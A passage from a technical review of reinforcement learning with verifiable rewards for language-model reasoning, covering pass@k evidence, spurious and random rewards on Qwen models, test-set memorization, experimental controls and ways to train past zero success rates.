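*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the average. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, including problems from a held-out test set. Other problems became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat or fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

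Some of this movement could come from chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts, it fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and it would solve the problem in a second batch 40% of the time without any training. A fair test would compare the trained model's results with a fresh batch from the starting model. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. Such training can work because a later group of attempts occasionally contains a success, which GRPO then reinforces strongly.

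A smaller test supports the sharpening view. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, found that RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The report calls this result decisive, but the drop in pass@64 could reflect a single problem in a set of 30. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and concluded that RLVR changes which answers they produce but not how they represent arithmetic errors.

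*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening alone can enable a model to solve new problems. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 44,000 attempts. Raising each step to 95% raises the success rate to 21%. The model then regularly solves a problem that it would almost never have solved in 256 attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

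Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new". A language model gives almost any text some probability, so a correct solution is almost always possible, though it may be too rare to find. A practical standard is to count a problem as newly solved if the model couldn't solve it in a realistic number of attempts before training but can afterwards. By that standard, RLVR sometimes teaches models to solve new problems, but a model trained on a fixed set of problems often loses the ability to solve about as many as it gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the question unresolved and says new behaviour is most likely near the limit of what the starting model can do.

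### When random rewards work

Gains after RLVR don't always come from the verifier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer key with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. The table shows the points gained on two mathematics tests:

| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
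| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Majority-vote labels added 27.1 points to Qwen's score on MATH-500, only 5.7 more than coin-flip rewards. This weakens some of the evidence for ungrounded rewards, because Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model for their main vote-training experiments. Random and wrong rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

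Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out a habit from pretraining. Qwen often writes Python while it reasons, even when it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. But if those accuracy rates had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have added only about eight points, so the habit alone can't account for the 21.4-point gain.

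Random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits because of GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would cancel on average. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its starting value, clipping blocks further pushes in that direction but not pushes back. A token that starts at 50% can reach this limit at 40% or 60%. A token that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping only ever blocks downward pushes and the net push is upward.

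Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was mainly recalling test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.8% and 2.4% on the same tests. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen completed none of the problems.

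The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 700 for training and 300 for validation at each of two lengths. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, which suggests it learned to do more than pick out its best existing answers. Llama didn't reach that level.

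This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen, but it doesn't prove that memory explains the whole effect. A habit that helps with competition mathematics may not help with long arithmetic. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains the effect because its training problems don't appear in Qwen's listed sources, but Wu and colleagues are concerned about the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe work that finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in other model families. They consider the cause an open question.

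The effect of training depends on the starting model and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Training one version on strings of random tokens also had very different results depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

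### Crediting the verifier

Measuring what a verifier contributes requires a second run that is identical except that the verdicts carry no information. On MATH-500, correct rewards beat coin-flip rewards by 7.7 points, so the answer key accounts for only about a quarter of the 29.1-point gain. Chaudhry's coin-flip run and the forecasting study with random labels are controls of this kind.

Rewarding rollouts by coin flip is an imperfect control because it also changes how many rollouts earn a reward. On a question where every answer is wrong, a real check provides no training signal, but coin flips still change the model. Shuffling the real verdicts among the rollouts for each question would keep the number of rewards the same and remove only their connection to the answers.

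The score before training must also be measured fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training. Wu and colleagues found that, before RL, Qwen models did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from RL came from the model adapting to that format. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with meaningless rewards. The test problems should also be newer than the model, and a claim of new ability needs results at large k (many attempts per problem).

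### Past a zero success rate

GRPO can't learn from a question on which every rollout fails. Rahman and colleagues ran into this with graph puzzles. Their smaller models solved none in 16 attempts, so they used only models with seven or eight billion parameters. Even a success rate of 0.1% gives a signal in fewer than one in 100 groups of eight. There are several ways around this limit, and each brings in something from outside the model:

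| Method | What it brings in |
|---|---|
| Easier problems first | Someone's ordering of the tasks, and a check for each one |
| Starting partway through a solution | The first part of a known solution |
| Hints or worked solutions | The answer, or a teacher's reasoning |
| Partial credit | The distance from a reference answer |
| Search with checks along the way | The rules that settle each step |

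For the pencil question, a developer could first ask the model for 17 × 24, or supply the product, 408, and ask only for the subtraction. Once the model does both steps reliably, it has a realistic chance of solving the full problem.

Worked solutions can go further, because they may contain steps that the model would hardly ever try. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then trained it with GRPO on harder problems, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The two methods differ in both the use of teacher solutions and the choice of problems,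 so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. But 20 solutions per round could hardly have covered the test problems directly. The teacher was prompted to check its own work and try several approaches, and the models may have picked up these general methods.

Partial credit helps when exact success is almost impossible. Wu and colleagues needed it because their arithmetic answers had many decimal places. For a model's answer a and a reference answer b, their reward was

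r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If no rollout reached 399 in the pencil problem, 389 would earn 0.487 and 417 would earn 0.477, so the model would still get a signal. Here the signal would be misleading, because the rollout that ended in 417 had done the multiplication correctly and the ones that ended in 389 had not.

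Search can find a solution that independent attempts would miss, without a teacher or a reference answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups search with distillation as a way to give the model solutions its own sampling wouldn't produce. AlphaProof's search could build on partial progress because Lean checked every tactic. An answer key can only check the final answer, so a search that relies on it alone has no signal for which partial solutions to continue.
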